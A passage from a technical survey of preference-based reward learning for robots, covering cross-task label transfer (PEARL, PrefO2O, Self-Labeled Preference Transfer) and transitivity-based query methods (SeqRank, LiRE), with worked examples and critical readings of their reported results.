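| Meta Reward Modeling, older text features | 64.9 | 69.0 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer text features | 65.2 | 69.6 |

Most of the competing methods used the older text features, which come from an existing reward model, so the third row is the fairer comparison. There, the lead over the best alternative is 0.4 percentage points on both datasets. Meta-learning seems to be responsible for the gain. When Cai and colleagues trained each user's weights separately, accuracy on PRISM fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below that of the shared model. Removing the extra emphasis on difficult users lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points.

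For the worst-served tenth of new users on PRISM, accuracy was about 38%, worse than guessing. This is partly because each user had only about three conversations for testing, so some would score badly by chance. But three conversations may also be too few to identify unusual preferences, even from a good starting point. Cai and colleagues measured only how well the reward models predict choices. They didn't train a language model on the personalised rewards, so it is unknown whether users would notice a difference in its answers.

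## Carrying labels from an old task to a new one

Few-shot preference learning still needs a person to answer some questions about every new task. Other methods need no new answers, because they use the labels people gave on earlier tasks to infer what those people would probably prefer on the new one. Like SURF, these methods produce pseudo-labels, but SURF starts from answers about the task being learned.

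The hard part is deciding which behaviours in the two tasks correspond. Suppose a person has compared several ways of closing a window, and the robot now has to learn to close a drawer. Each of those judgements should apply to some pair of drawer clips, but comparing the recorded states directly won't show which pair, because they describe different objects and may contain different numbers of measurements.

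### Matching two sets by the distances within them

*Optimal transport* is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least work. In *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) compare it to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far.

Let the source items be $x_1, \dots, x_M$ with weights $u_i$ that add up to 1, and the target items $y_1, \dots, y_N$ with weights $v_j$ that also add up to 1. A *transport plan* $\Gamma$ is a table in which $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the weight that moves from $x_i$ to $y_j$. Row $i$ must add up to $u_i$ and column $j$ to $v_j$. If $c(x_i,y_j)$ is the cost of moving one unit of weight, the best plan solves

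$$\min_{\Gamma} \sum_{i,j} c(x_i,y_j)\,\Gamma_{ij}$$

A plan can divide one item's weight among several others. The plan matters more than its cost for carrying labels over, because the plan's large entries show which items correspond.

This version needs a cost for moving between a source item and a target item, which is exactly what two different tasks lack. The *Gromov–Wasserstein distance* uses only the distances within each set, $d_X$ and $d_Y$:

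$$\min_{\Gamma} \sum_{i,i',j,j'} \big| d_X(x_i,x_{i'}) - d_Y(y_j,y_{j'}) \big|^2\, \Gamma_{ij}\,\Gamma_{i'j'}$$

A plan scores well if it sends neighbours to neighbours and distant items to distant items. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two agents each have three states arranged in a line. The method can match one line to the other even if the states look nothing alike.

The best plan also depends on the distance measure chosen for the program. Zhu and colleagues recommend rescaling measurements in different units so that no single one dominates. If a state lists the gripper's position in millimetres and the drawer's opening in metres, the plan will match gripper movements, and the drawer will have almost no effect.

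### PEARL: labels as weighted sums

PEARL, which Liu, Du and colleagues first posted in 2023, uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance to carry preference labels between tasks. The items are trajectories. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, the two tasks must share an action space, but their states can differ. The method has four steps:

1. The program finds the best plan $\Gamma$ between the source trajectories and a set of unlabelled target trajectories.
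2. For every pair of target trajectories, it computes a weighted sum of the source labels:

$$z(y_j,y_{j'}) = \sum_{i}\sum_{i'\neq i} \Gamma_{ij}\,\Gamma_{i'j'}\; z(x_i,x_{i'})$$

3. It rescales these sums so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1, then rounds each to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5.
4. It trains a reward model on the resulting labels.

A source label counts heavily in the sum if its first trajectory matches $y_j$ and its second matches $y_{j'}$. Suppose a person preferred $x_1$ to $x_2$, so $z(x_1,x_2)=1$ and $z(x_2,x_1)=0$, and the program has found this plan:

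| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Then

$$z(y_1,y_2) = 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0 = 0.16$$
$$z(y_2,y_1) = 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0 = 0.01$$

Rescaling turns 0.16 into 1 and 0.01 into 0, so the new label is that $y_1$ is better than $y_2$.

The rescaled values don't show how good the match was. If the plan's entries were 0.26 and 0.24 instead of 0.4 and 0.1, the plan would be close to a guess. The two sums would be about 0.068 and 0.058, but rescaling would still turn them into 1 and 0.

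A worse problem in this example is that a plan matching $x_1$ to $y_2$ and $x_2$ to $y_1$ fits exactly as well, because each set has two trajectories and therefore only one distance. That plan reverses the label. The program doesn't use the labels to find the plan, so they can't determine which of the two it chooses.

Larger sets of trajectories usually have enough structure to rule out the reversed plan. If three source trajectories lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and the target trajectories do too, reversing the order would match a gap of 1 with a gap of 2. But some symmetry can remain in realistic cases. In *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated walker to imitate one recording of a running cheetah, guided only by the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. The walker learned to move forward or backward depending on the random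 seed. Their theory predicts this error, since it guarantees the right behaviour only up to transformations that leave all distances unchanged, such as reflections.

### Rewards with a spread

Some transferred labels will be wrong, so PEARL's reward model predicts a Gaussian distribution for each step, with a mean and a spread, rather than a single number. The spread can represent uncertainty where the labels conflict.

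To see why this helps, suppose the model gives the better segment 3 more points of total reward than the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better segment is then preferred with probability 0.953. A label's effect on the reward is proportional to 1 minus the probability of the choice it records. This is 0.047 for a correct label and 0.953 for a wrong one, so a wrong label has about 20 times the effect. Now suppose the gap is uncertain, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4, and training averages the loss over random draws of the gap. The average probability falls to about 0.75, and a wrong label has only about three times the effect of a correct one.

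Training on this averaged loss alone would shrink the spread to zero, because random variation always raises the average. Such a model therefore needs an extra term to maintain the spread.

The Gaussian rewards help against scattered errors but are little use if the whole plan is reversed, because the wrong labels then agree with one another and the model has no conflict to detect. PEARL uses one plan to produce every label. With 100 target trajectories, it can label 4,950 pairs without asking anyone about them, and a bad plan can make most of those labels wrong.

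### PrefO2O: matching comparisons instead of trajectories

*PrefO2O*, from October 2026, addresses two of these weaknesses. It matches behaviour in a learned space instead of the raw states and actions, and it gives doubtful labels less weight.

Training on the source tasks needs only 100 human labels per task. It involves three networks, which learn together:

- An encoder turns each segment into a short list of numbers $z$. Each task has its own small input layer, so states can differ in length, but all tasks share the remaining layers.
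- A second network takes the difference between two segments, $\Delta z = z_A - z_B$, compresses it into a vector $e$, and tries to reconstruct $\Delta z$ from $e$. Training requires $e$ to predict the person's answer and to have a similar average and spread on every source task.
- A reward model learns from the labels to score $z$.

On the new task, the agent runs the PEBBLE loop, starting from the pretrained encoder and reward model. Instead of querying a person, the program matches a batch of new pairs to the stored source pairs by their vectors $e$, again with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. Each source pair then votes for its own label, with a weight equal to its entry in the plan. If $\bar p_j(y)$ is the share of the vote for answer $y$ (first, second or tie) on target pair $j$, the winning answer becomes the pseudo-label, and its weight in the reward model's loss is

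$$w_j = \max_y \bar p_j(y) \cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_j}{\bar D}\right)$$

Here $D_j$ is the error in reconstructing $\Delta z$ for that pair and $\bar D$ is the average error on source pairs. A large error suggests that the comparison is unlike any in the source tasks. Suppose the votes split 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the reconstruction error is half the source average, the weight is $0.7 \times 0.61 \approx 0.42$. If it is twice the average, the weight is $0.7 \times 0.14 \approx 0.09$. With only three answers, the winning answer's share of the vote is always at least a third, so the filtering depends mostly on the reconstruction error.

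The program also draws 80% of each batch at first from familiar pairs, whose errors are lower than those of the worst fifth of source pairs. Over the run, it raises the share of unfamiliar pairs and tightens the familiarity test until nearly every pair counts as unfamiliar.

Matching comparisons doesn't fully remove the risk of a reversed plan. Swapping the two segments in every pair changes the sign of every $\Delta z$ but leaves the distances between them unchanged. Since the Gromov–Wasserstein distance depends only on these distances, a plan that reverses all the labels could fit nearly as well as the right one. Ordinary optimal transport would avoid this by comparing the vectors directly, which is possible because both sets lie in the same learned space. Still, *PrefO2O* reports more accurate pseudo-labels than PEARL on all three of its test suites, so complete reversals were probably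 rare.

### How well PrefO2O did

The experiments covered five Meta-World tasks, two from Robosuite (another robot-arm simulator) and walking in the Control Suite, with five runs each. Most Meta-World agents learned from three source tasks, or 300 human labels in total. *PrefO2O* reports that its method beat PEARL on every task and matched or exceeded two agents with privileged information: PEBBLE with scripted labels on the target task, and SAC trained on the true reward. Neither of those two agents had a pretrained reward model, so part of the method's advantage comes from pretraining.

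The paper's summary describes the method as equal to ones trained with real human feedback, but the comparison with PEBBLE used scripted labels. The only baseline with human labels on the target task was few-shot preference learning, which performed poorly with 100 of them. This comparison puts the baseline at a disadvantage because it was pretrained on only 300 labels, whereas Hejna and Sadigh's main experiment used 1.5 million scripted ones. The result does show that few-shot preference learning needs a lot of source data, which matters if people have to supply it.

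PEARL, which originally works from fixed data, also ran in a modified form that used PrefO2O's online training loop. It is unclear whether this version kept PEARL's Gaussian rewards.

When the source labels came from a different robot, PrefO2O's performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points in transfers between Meta-World and Robosuite in both directions. Label accuracy fell sharply for PEARL and for RL-VLM-F, which uses a vision-language model to judge images of the robot. The drop for RL-VLM-F is puzzling because the method uses nothing from the source tasks, so changing the source robot shouldn't affect it. Until someone explains that result, the comparison between robots is weaker evidence than the comparison on a single robot.

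*PrefO2O* also tested its method with each component removed in turn. Matching raw trajectories instead of encoded ones hurt results most consistently. Agents learned more slowly, had lower final performance and varied more between runs. Removing the pretrained reward model mainly slowed early learning, and on several tasks the agent caught up later. The confidence weights and the selection of familiar pairs made little difference on easy tasks such as closing a drawer, but mattered more for stacking cubes, where the source tasks (lifting, and picking and placing) include nothing like the precise final placement.

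Policies trained in simulation were then tested on a real Kinova arm, ten times on each of two tasks. PrefO2O succeeded seven times at stacking cubes, compared with two for PEARL, and six times at picking and placing an object, compared with one for PEARL.

### Self-Labeled Preference Transfer: recognising a style

In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) carry over a different kind of label, one that names a style, such as grasping a cup low or high. The labels don't rank the styles, because the right one depends on what the user asks for. They work with a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements.

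The method adapts a policy from demonstrations in two stages, without learning a reward. First, the model trains on labelled demonstrations of the source tasks, learning both to act in a requested style and to answer questions about a recording, such as "Did the robot grasp the object low or high?" Then a frozen copy of the model answers the same question about each unlabelled demonstration of the new task. The program adds the answer to that demonstration's instruction, and the policy trains on the result.

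Hong and colleagues tested five pairs of styles in simulation. Each pair had eight source tasks, with 100 demonstrations per style per task, and one target task with 100 demonstrations. The frozen model labelled 96.4% of the target demonstrations correctly. An off-the-shelf vision-language model labelled 51.8% correctly, about as good as guessing, but it did not receive the gripper-position data that the trained model did.

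After training on these labels, the robot followed the requested style in 83.8% of trials, compared with 59.4% after naive fine-tuning on the same target demonstrations without style labels. A robot that ignored the request would score about 50%. Task success was similar, at 89.2% with the labels and 88.0% without them.

Further tests on two of the target tasks help explain the gain. The table gives percentages, and every row starts from the same source-trained model.

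| Training on the new task | Placement: success | Placement: style followed | Grasp height: success | Grasp height: style followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 80 | 85 | 88 |
| Demonstrations without style labels | 69 | 52 | 95 | 50 |
| Shuffled style labels | 66 | 50 | 92 | 55 |
| The model's own labels | 86 | 83 | 95 | 90 |
| 10 demonstrations with true labels | 81 | 75 | 91 | 86 |
| 100 demonstrations with true labels | 84 | 98 | 98 | 96 |

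The source-trained model could follow the styles on a new task, but it was worse at the task itself. Ordinary fine-tuning largely erased its control over style, while fine-tuning with the model's own labels preserved it. Shuffled labels did not preserve it, so the benefit came from labels that matched the demonstrations, not from the extra words in the instruction.

Some of the smaller gaps may be noise. On grasp height, the model labelled every demonstration correctly, so its labels were identical to the 100 true labels, yet the results in those two rows differ by six points. On placement, where 10% of the model's labels were wrong, the gap is 15 points, and label errors probably explain part of it.

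Hong and colleagues transferred two kinds of choices between tasks on a real robot. The choice between passing near an obstacle and keeping well away from it went from pick-and-place to pushing a bowl, and the choice between a direct shot and a bank shot went from air hockey to billiards. The robot followed the request in 37 of 40 trials, compared with 21 of 40 after naive fine-tuning.

The method saves less human work than PEARL or PrefO2O, because someone still has to demonstrate the new task in every style. A person who has just recorded a low grasp can label it in a second, and in the table, ten labelled demonstrations come fairly close to the full method. The method is better suited to a large collection of existing recordings that nobody labelled for style.

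### What carries over

Hong and colleagues distinguish how a robot performs a task from what it accomplishes. Their method transfers only information about how to perform the task, since demonstrations of the new task show the goal. PEARL and PrefO2O have no demonstrations of the new task and no answers about it, so they can learn about its goal only from labels on other tasks.

*PrefO2O* gives some evidence of what those labels contain. In its learned space, the direction that separates preferred from rejected segments correlated most strongly with how much closer the gripper came to the object. It correlated less with how straight the gripper's path was, and least with how smoothly the gripper moved. Some matches also reflected whether the gripper properly engaged the object, such as one between a comparison from sweeping an object into a hole and a comparison from opening a door.

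A preference for approaching the object directly is useful on nearly every manipulation task, and on some it is most of what the robot needs. For example, an arm that moves straight to a button and keeps going will press it. But this preference doesn't determine whether the robot should open a door or close it. If a person had labelled only door-opening clips and the new task was to close the door, the labels would give the program plenty of evidence for moving the door the wrong way. The experiments don't test this case, because none of their five Meta-World tasks is the reverse of another.

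| Method | What the tasks must have in common | What the method needs from the new task | How a bad match would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | An action space, and similar distances among trajectories | Unlabelled trajectories | The robot learns a consistent but wrong behaviour, which may differ between runs |
| PrefO2O | Reasons for preferring one behaviour to another | The agent's own unlabelled experience | Split votes and high reconstruction errors if the behaviour is new, but possibly neither if only the goal has changed |
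| Self-Labeled Preference Transfer | A fixed vocabulary of styles | Demonstrations that include every style | The robot completes the task but often in the wrong style |

The fixed vocabulary in Self-Labeled Preference Transfer creates another risk. It has no label for "neither", so the model would label a grasp at the middle of a cup as low or high, and the policy would learn from that label.

In PEARL, a high Gromov–Wasserstein cost suggests that the two tasks have different structures, but a low cost doesn't rule out a reversed plan. PrefO2O's confidence weights have a similar limitation, because a clip of a gripper moving smoothly to a door handle looks familiar whether the door should open or close.

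A few human answers would expose these errors. If a person judges 20 pairs from the new task, labels that are 90% accurate should agree with about 18 of the answers, labels no better than chance with about 10, and completely reversed labels with almost none. The check would take less than two minutes at the pace that Christiano and colleagues measured. If the labels were completely reversed, the program could correct them by flipping every one.

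## Deducing unasked comparisons from transitivity

The pseudo-labels in SURF, PEARL and PrefO2O are guesses about what a person would say. Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. When they are, a program can also deduce labels, called *inferred labels*, from the answers a person has already given on the same task.

Ordinary queries rarely allow such deductions, because each one usually shows two clips the person has never seen. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address this with SeqRank, a method in which every query after the first pairs a new clip with one already shown. $N$ answers therefore involve $N+1$ clips instead of $2N$.

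### Which old clip to show again

SeqRank has two versions. In *sequential comparison*, the person compares each new clip with the one just before it. In *best-so-far comparison*, which Hwang and colleagues call root pairwise comparison, the person compares each new clip with the best one so far.

They illustrate both versions with ten clips whose true rewards, in order of appearance, are 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10. The person gives nine answers in both versions.

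Under sequential comparison, the answers divide the clips into runs that steadily rise or fall: 2–5, 5–1, 1–8, 8–6–4–3 and 3–7–9–10. Transitivity determines the order of every pair within a run, but not of pairs that span a turning point. For example, the person has said that 5 is better than both 2 and 1, but this doesn't show which of 2 and 1 is better. A run of two clips gives one labelled pair and a run of four gives six, so the total is $1+1+1+6+6=15$. Nine of these are answers and six are inferred labels.

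Under best-so-far comparison, a new clip that wins must be better than every earlier clip, because the clip it beat was better than all the others. If the new clip loses, the comparison provides only the label the person gave.

| New clip | Best so far | Winner | Labelled pairs gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | New clip | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | Old clip | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | New clip | 3 |
| 6, 4, 3 and 7 | 8 | Old clip each time | 4 |
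| 9 | 8 | New clip | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | New clip | 9 |

The total is 26 pairs, 17 of them inferred. The last two clips win 17 of the 26.

### How many pairs an answer yields

Hwang and colleagues define "feedback efficiency" as the number of labelled training pairs each answer produces. It does not measure how well the agent performs with a given amount of feedback.

The average for best-so-far comparison is easy to derive if the clips arrive in random order. The $n$-th clip is the best so far with probability $1/n$, in which case it gains $n-1$ pairs. Otherwise it gains one. The expected gain is

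$$\frac{1}{n}(n-1) + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\cdot 1 = 2\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)$$

Adding this up from the second clip to the $M$-th gives $2(M - H_M)$ pairs, where $H_M = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1M$ is the harmonic number. Since $H_M$ grows much more slowly than $M$, the number of pairs per answer approaches two as the session gets longer.

For sequential comparison, consider two clips that are $k$ places apart. They get a label only if all the clips from one to the other steadily rise or steadily fall. Those $k+1$ clips have $(k+1)!$ possible orders, and two of them qualify. There are $M-k$ such pairs of positions, so the expected number of labelled pairs is

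$$\sum_{k=1}^{M-1} (M-k)\,\frac{2}{(k+1)!}$$

In a long session, each answer therefore adds $\sum_{k\ge1} 2/(k+1)! = 2(e-2) \approx 1.437$ pairs.

Hwang and colleagues report a slightly lower figure, $1/(e-2) \approx 1.392$. The difference appears with only four clips. Of their 24 possible orders, two give six pairs, twelve give four and ten give three, an average of $90/24 = 3.75$. The paper's recurrence gives 3.72 because, after the first run ends, it treats the clips from the turning point onward as a fresh random order. But a turning point is usually an especially good or bad clip, so the run that follows tends to be longer than average. The error is small and doesn't change which version yields more pairs.

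These are the exact averages for sessions of different lengths:

| Answers in the session | Sequential: pairs per answer | Best so far: pairs per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.37 | 1.57 |
| 20 | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 1.43 | 1.92 |

The number of labeled pairs varies a lot between sessions. With ten clips, best-so-far comparison gives 14.1 on average with a standard deviation of 4.7, so the 26 in the example is unusually high. If the best clip comes first, no labels can be inferred.

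Hwang and colleagues also prove that, with high probability over many sessions, each version yields at least half its expected number of pairs. That half is 0.696 pairs per answer for sequential comparison and 1 for best-so-far. This guarantee adds nothing, because every answer is itself a labelled pair and so both versions always yield at least 1 pair per answer.

### Labels that depend on one another

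If the answers "A beats B" and "B beats C" are correct, "A beats C" follows from them and adds no new information about the person's preferences. Doubling the number of labels this way therefore doesn't double the evidence. If one of the answers is wrong, the inferred label may be wrong too.

Standard results on how well a model generalises assume independent training examples, so Hwang and colleagues use a version that allows for dependence. In their bound, the gap between the reward model's loss on its training labels and its loss on new pairs is proportional to

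$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta + 1}{S}}$$

Here $S$ is the total number of labels, and $\Delta$ is the largest number of other labels that any one label depends on. For independent pairs, $\Delta$ is zero. For best-so-far comparison, the paper's upper limit on $\Delta$ and the expected number of labels both grow in proportion to the number of clips in a session, so making a session longer does little to tighten this part of the bound.

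They conclude that, as the number of sessions $T$ grows, best-so-far comparison converges at the same rate as independent pairs, while sequential comparison is slower by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln T}$. These rates treat the number of clips per session as a constant, so methods with the same rate can still need very different numbers of sessions. The extra factor for sequential comparison looks like a product of the proof, because a session with a fixed number of clips has a fixed maximum number of labels, and $\Delta$ therefore can't keep growing with $T$.

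### Results with scripted and human answers

The main experiments added SeqRank to Meta-Reward-Net and used a scripted teacher that never made mistakes. The table gives average returns for the first five tasks and success rates for the other six, with standard deviations over ten runs.

| Task | Answers | Independent pairs | Sequential | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 400 | 863 ± 85 | 884 ± 72 | 908 ± 66 |
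| Cheetah, running | 200 | 690 ± 93 | 716 ± 117 | 739 ± 101 |
| Four-legged, walking | 1,000 | 354 ± 184 | 480 ± 235 | 729 ± 274 |
| Humanoid, walking | 40,000 | 114 ± 81 | 141 ± 34 | 164 ± 72 |
| Hopper, hopping | 4,000 | 26 ± 37 | 37 ± 60 | 100 ± 71 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 96% ± 8 | 97% ± 4 | 98% ± 6 |
| Door Open | 10,000 | 78% ± 41 | 77% ± 41 | 98% ± 5 |
| Drawer Open | 20,000 | 65% ± 42 | 72% ± 45 | 90% ± 32 |
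| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 68% ± 35 | 56% ± 48 | 88% ± 31 |
| Window Open | 1,000 | 56% ± 45 | 66% ± 37 | 71% ± 41 |
| Hammer | 10,000 | 31% ± 25 | 31% ± 35 | 49% ± 41 |

Hwang and colleagues summarise these results as gains of 29.0% on locomotion and 25.0% on manipulation for best-so-far comparison. Both figures are relative increases in the average over tasks, so the manipulation gain is a rise in average success rate from 66% to 82%. The four-legged robot accounts for almost two thirds of the locomotion gain, which would be about 13% without it.

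Best-so-far comparison had the highest average on each of the eleven tasks, which would be very unlikely if it made no difference, even though the runs vary so much that chance could explain its lead on most individual tasks. The lead is more than twice its standard error only on four-legged walking and hopping. The evidence for sequential comparison is much weaker. It raised the average by 10.3% on locomotion but only 1.2% on manipulation, where it did worse than independent pairs on three of the six tasks.

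Hwang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 35 people trained the Cheetah to run. Five started from scratch and gave 200 answers. The other 30 gave 20 answers each to fine-tune models already trained on scripted answers. In the runs from scratch, best-so-far comparison earned 47.7% more reward than independent pairs, and sequential comparison earned 38.6% more. Five people are too few for a precise estimate, but the direction of the results matches the simulations.

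The participants also rated their satisfaction with each method from one to five. Independent pairs averaged 2.20, sequential comparison 3.00 and best-so-far comparison 3.93. Participants said it was convenient to compare each clip with their favourite. The conference slides by Hwang and colleagues describe the burden of ordinary queries as having to remember $2N$ clips for $N$ answers. With best-so-far comparison, the person already knows one clip in nearly every query, a benefit that doesn't depend on the inferred labels.

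In a final test, a real UR-5 robot arm had to place a block at a target. The policy learned in simulation for 20,000 steps, then on the real arm for 3,000 steps with 800 answers. It succeeded 34.4% of the time with independent pairs, 41.0% with sequential comparison and 50.5% with best-so-far comparison. The reward model's accuracy rose in the same order, from 75.8% to 80.9% to 84.9%.

### What an inferred label adds

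The reward model gives each clip a single total reward, so its rankings are always transitive. If it scores clip A above B and B above C, it already scores A above C, even without a label for that pair. It is therefore not obvious why adding inferred labels would help.

Suppose the current totals are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The Bradley–Terry model gives each of the person's two answers a probability of 0.731 and the inferred label a probability of 0.881. A label's pull on the totals is 1 minus its probability, which is 0.269 for each answer and 0.119 for the inferred label. With only the two answers, training pushes A up and C down by 0.269 each, while the two pulls on B cancel. Adding the inferred label increases both movements to 0.388. This changes how far apart A and C end up and how quickly they get there, but not their order, which was already correct.

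An inferred label therefore acts mainly as extra weight on the existing answers. This can still help, because a neural network with a limited number of training steps may not fit every answer, and a label that compares the best clip with the worst strongly corrects large errors. But the extra weight is uneven. In the ten-clip example, the preferred clip in most labels under best-so-far comparison is one of the last two clips.

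The number of labeled pairs can be a misleading measure of how much information the person has given. In a best-so-far session, the $n$-th clip has only a $1/n$ chance of winning, so the answers become more predictable as the session goes on. Nine answers in such a session produce more labels than nine comparisons of independent pairs, but they provide only about 6.2 bits of information, compared with 9 bits when either clip in each independent pair is equally likely to win.

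The gain might come from the choice of comparisons rather than the number of labels. Best-so-far comparison repeatedly compares new behaviour with the best available, which could teach the reward model to distinguish excellent behaviour from good. The manipulation results fit this explanation. Sequential comparison produces more than 40% extra labels but gained almost nothing, whereas best-so-far comparison produces up to 100% extra and gained 25%. On locomotion, the gains were closer to what the label counts alone would suggest. The main experiments can't separate the two explanations, because they change the questions and add the inferred labels at the same time. A run that used the best-so-far questions but trained only on the actual answers would separate them.

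### LiRE: a complete ranked list

SeqRank leaves many pairs unranked. In the ten-clip example, best-so-far comparison never determines how 6, 4, 3 and 7 compare with one another, because all four lost to 8. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) ask more questions until every clip has a place in a ranked list. Their method, LiRE, uses a fixed dataset of past behaviour, so the agent doesn't collect new experience.

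LiRE places each new clip by binary search:

1. The person compares the new clip with one from the middle of the list.
2. If the new clip is better, the search continues in the upper half. If it is worse, the search continues in the lower half.
3. If the two are equally good, the new clip joins the other clip's group and the search ends.
4. If the search runs out of clips without a tie, the new clip forms its own group at that point.

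With the ten clips from the earlier example and no ties, LiRE needs 24 answers to sort the list. This settles all 45 pairs, or 1.9 pairs per answer. Best-so-far comparison settled 2.9 pairs per answer on this lucky order, but its average is 1.57. The advantage of a list grows with its length, because the number of pairs among $M$ clips grows as $M^2$, while the number of answers grows only as $M \log M$.

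Ties greatly reduce the number of answers needed. In the experiments, the scripted teacher called two 25-step clips equal if their total rewards, out of a possible 250, differed by less than 12.5. Choi and colleagues started a new list after every 100 answers. Each list held about 47 clips in about nine groups, and placing a clip took about 2.1 answers. Sorting 47 clips without ties would take more than four answers per clip. With ties counted as labelled pairs, LiRE produced an average of 11.3 pairs per answer, compared with 2.2 for sequential comparison on the same data. The sequential figure is above its theoretical average of 1.437, probably because ties make the runs longer.

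However, ties of this kind aren't transitive. Suppose three clips have total rewards of 100, 110 and 120. The teacher would call the first two equal and the last two equal, but would prefer the third to the first. If the first and third clips both tie with the second during the search, LiRE puts all three in one group and labels them equal. A wide threshold for ties therefore reduces the number of answers needed from the teacher but hides real differences. When Choi and colleagues widened the threshold to 25, LiRE's performance on one button-pressing task fell to about the level of independent pairs.

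### A loss that keeps separating good clips from bad

LiRE also changes the formula that turns rewards into preferences. In place of the exponential, it uses the total reward itself:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{R(\sigma^1)}{R(\sigma^1)+R(\sigma^2)}, \qquad R(\sigma) = \sum_t \big(1 + \tanh f(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the output of the network. Adding 1 keeps every reward positive, so the probability is always valid.

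The usual formula depends on the difference between the totals, while this linear one depends on their ratio. If two clips have totals of 25 and 20, the usual formula gives the better one a probability of 0.993, and training on that pair has almost finished. The linear formula gives only 0.556, so training continues to push the two totals apart. To reach 0.99, the better clip would need a total 99 times as large as the other's. The rewards of good clips therefore end up much further apart than under the usual formula.

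Choi and colleagues argue that a ranked list also gives the reward model information about how strong each preference is. If A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then the gap between A and C must be larger than the gap between B and C. This is true, but the list gives only the order of the items, not the size of the gaps between them. If a list contains forty slightly different failures and a few successes, the failures take up most of the ranks, even though the differences between them hardly matter.

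### How much each part of LiRE contributes

Choi and colleagues tested LiRE on new datasets because an agent can perform well on some popular datasets even when it trains on wrong rewards. Their main dataset covers eight Meta-World tasks and uses experience from agents that were still learning. On these tasks, an agent trained with all rewards set to zero performed poorly, while one trained on the true reward averaged 86% success.

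With 500 labels from independent pairs, the ordinary method succeeded 9.6% of the time on one button-pressing task and 24.8% on Sweep Into. The same offline algorithm reached 12.1% and 24.7% with a reward of zero everywhere, so the labels had not helped on either task.

LiRE averaged a 75% success rate over the eight tasks with the same 500 answers. Because LiRE changes both the queries and the formula, the table separates the effects of the two changes. The table gives average success rates for 500 answers and six runs per task.

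| Queries | Usual formula | Linear formula | Usual formula, longer training | Linear formula, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 40% | 54% | 57% | Not reported |
| Sequential comparison | 50% | 62% | Not reported | Not reported |
| LiRE's ranked lists | 46% | 75% | 75% | 81% |

With the standard 300 passes over the labels and the usual formula, ranked lists did only slightly better than independent pairs and slightly worse than sequential comparison. The linear formula alone helped more than the lists alone. Most of LiRE's advantage came from combining the two.

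Longer training changes this picture. After 5,000 passes, ranked lists with the usual formula reached 75%, the same as LiRE had reached with the linear formula after 300. Much of the benefit of the linear formula therefore seems to be that it reaches a good result sooner. The lists kept a lead of about 18 points over independent pairs, so their benefit isn't just faster fitting. (In the last column, two tasks have identical results to two decimal places, which may be a copying error, so the 81% is slightly uncertain.)

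Choi and colleagues found further evidence by varying the number of answers in each list while keeping the total at 500 answers and the formula linear.

| Answers per list | Button press from above | Lever pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent pairs) | 37% | 70% |
| 2 | 59% | 70% |
| 10 | 54% | 70% |
| 20 | 65% | 93% |
| 50 | 71% | 93% |
| 100 | 67% | 96% |
| 500 | 78% | 99% |

A single long list did best on both tasks, although it covered far fewer different clips. Comparing a smaller set of clips with one another was more useful than making isolated comparisons of many. On Lever Pull, the benefit appeared only once the lists were fairly long.

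These results still don't show that the inferred labels are responsible, because binary search also changes which comparisons the person makes. It starts in the middle of the list and moves towards clips of similar quality, so each answer is hard to predict. Unlike best-so-far comparison, it therefore gets close to one bit of information from every answer when there are no ties. Training on the person's answers alone would again test whether the inferred labels help.

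On the task of sweeping an object, LiRE did worse than independent pairs with the usual formula, reaching 76% with 1,000 answers compared with 91%. Its advantage over SeqRank was measured against the sequential version, and the best-so-far version had done much better than the sequential one in experiments by Hwang and colleagues.

One of the authors of LiRE gave 200 real answers for each method on a new dataset for the button-pressing task:

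| Queries | Usual formula | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 38% | 43% |
| Sequential comparison | 41% | 74% |
| LiRE's ranked lists | 78% | 91% |

Here the lists made a large difference even with the usual formula. But this result comes from one task and one person, who knew which method each set of answers was for.

LiRE also has the practical disadvantage that each question depends on the last answer, so several people can't work on one list at the same time. They can label independent pairs in parallel, or build separate lists. Choi and colleagues point out that LiRE needs fewer answers. With 200 answers, it averaged 66% on the eight tasks, compared with 44% for independent pairs with 1,000. That comparison also includes the change of formula, but independent pairs with the linear formula reached 54% with 500 answers, so LiRE still has a clear advantage.

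The program can also train on the whole finished list at once instead of splitting it into pairs. Choi and colleagues found that this did worse on most tasks. With 500 answers, it averaged 67%, compared with 75% for pairs, although it reached nearly 100% on the sweeping task where LiRE had struggled.

### Asking for a ranking directly

SeqRank and LiRE build rankings out of two-way comparisons. The alternative is to show several options at once and have the person rank them. The usual model for such answers is the *Plackett–Luce model*, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best option, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For $K$ options with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$, listed from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

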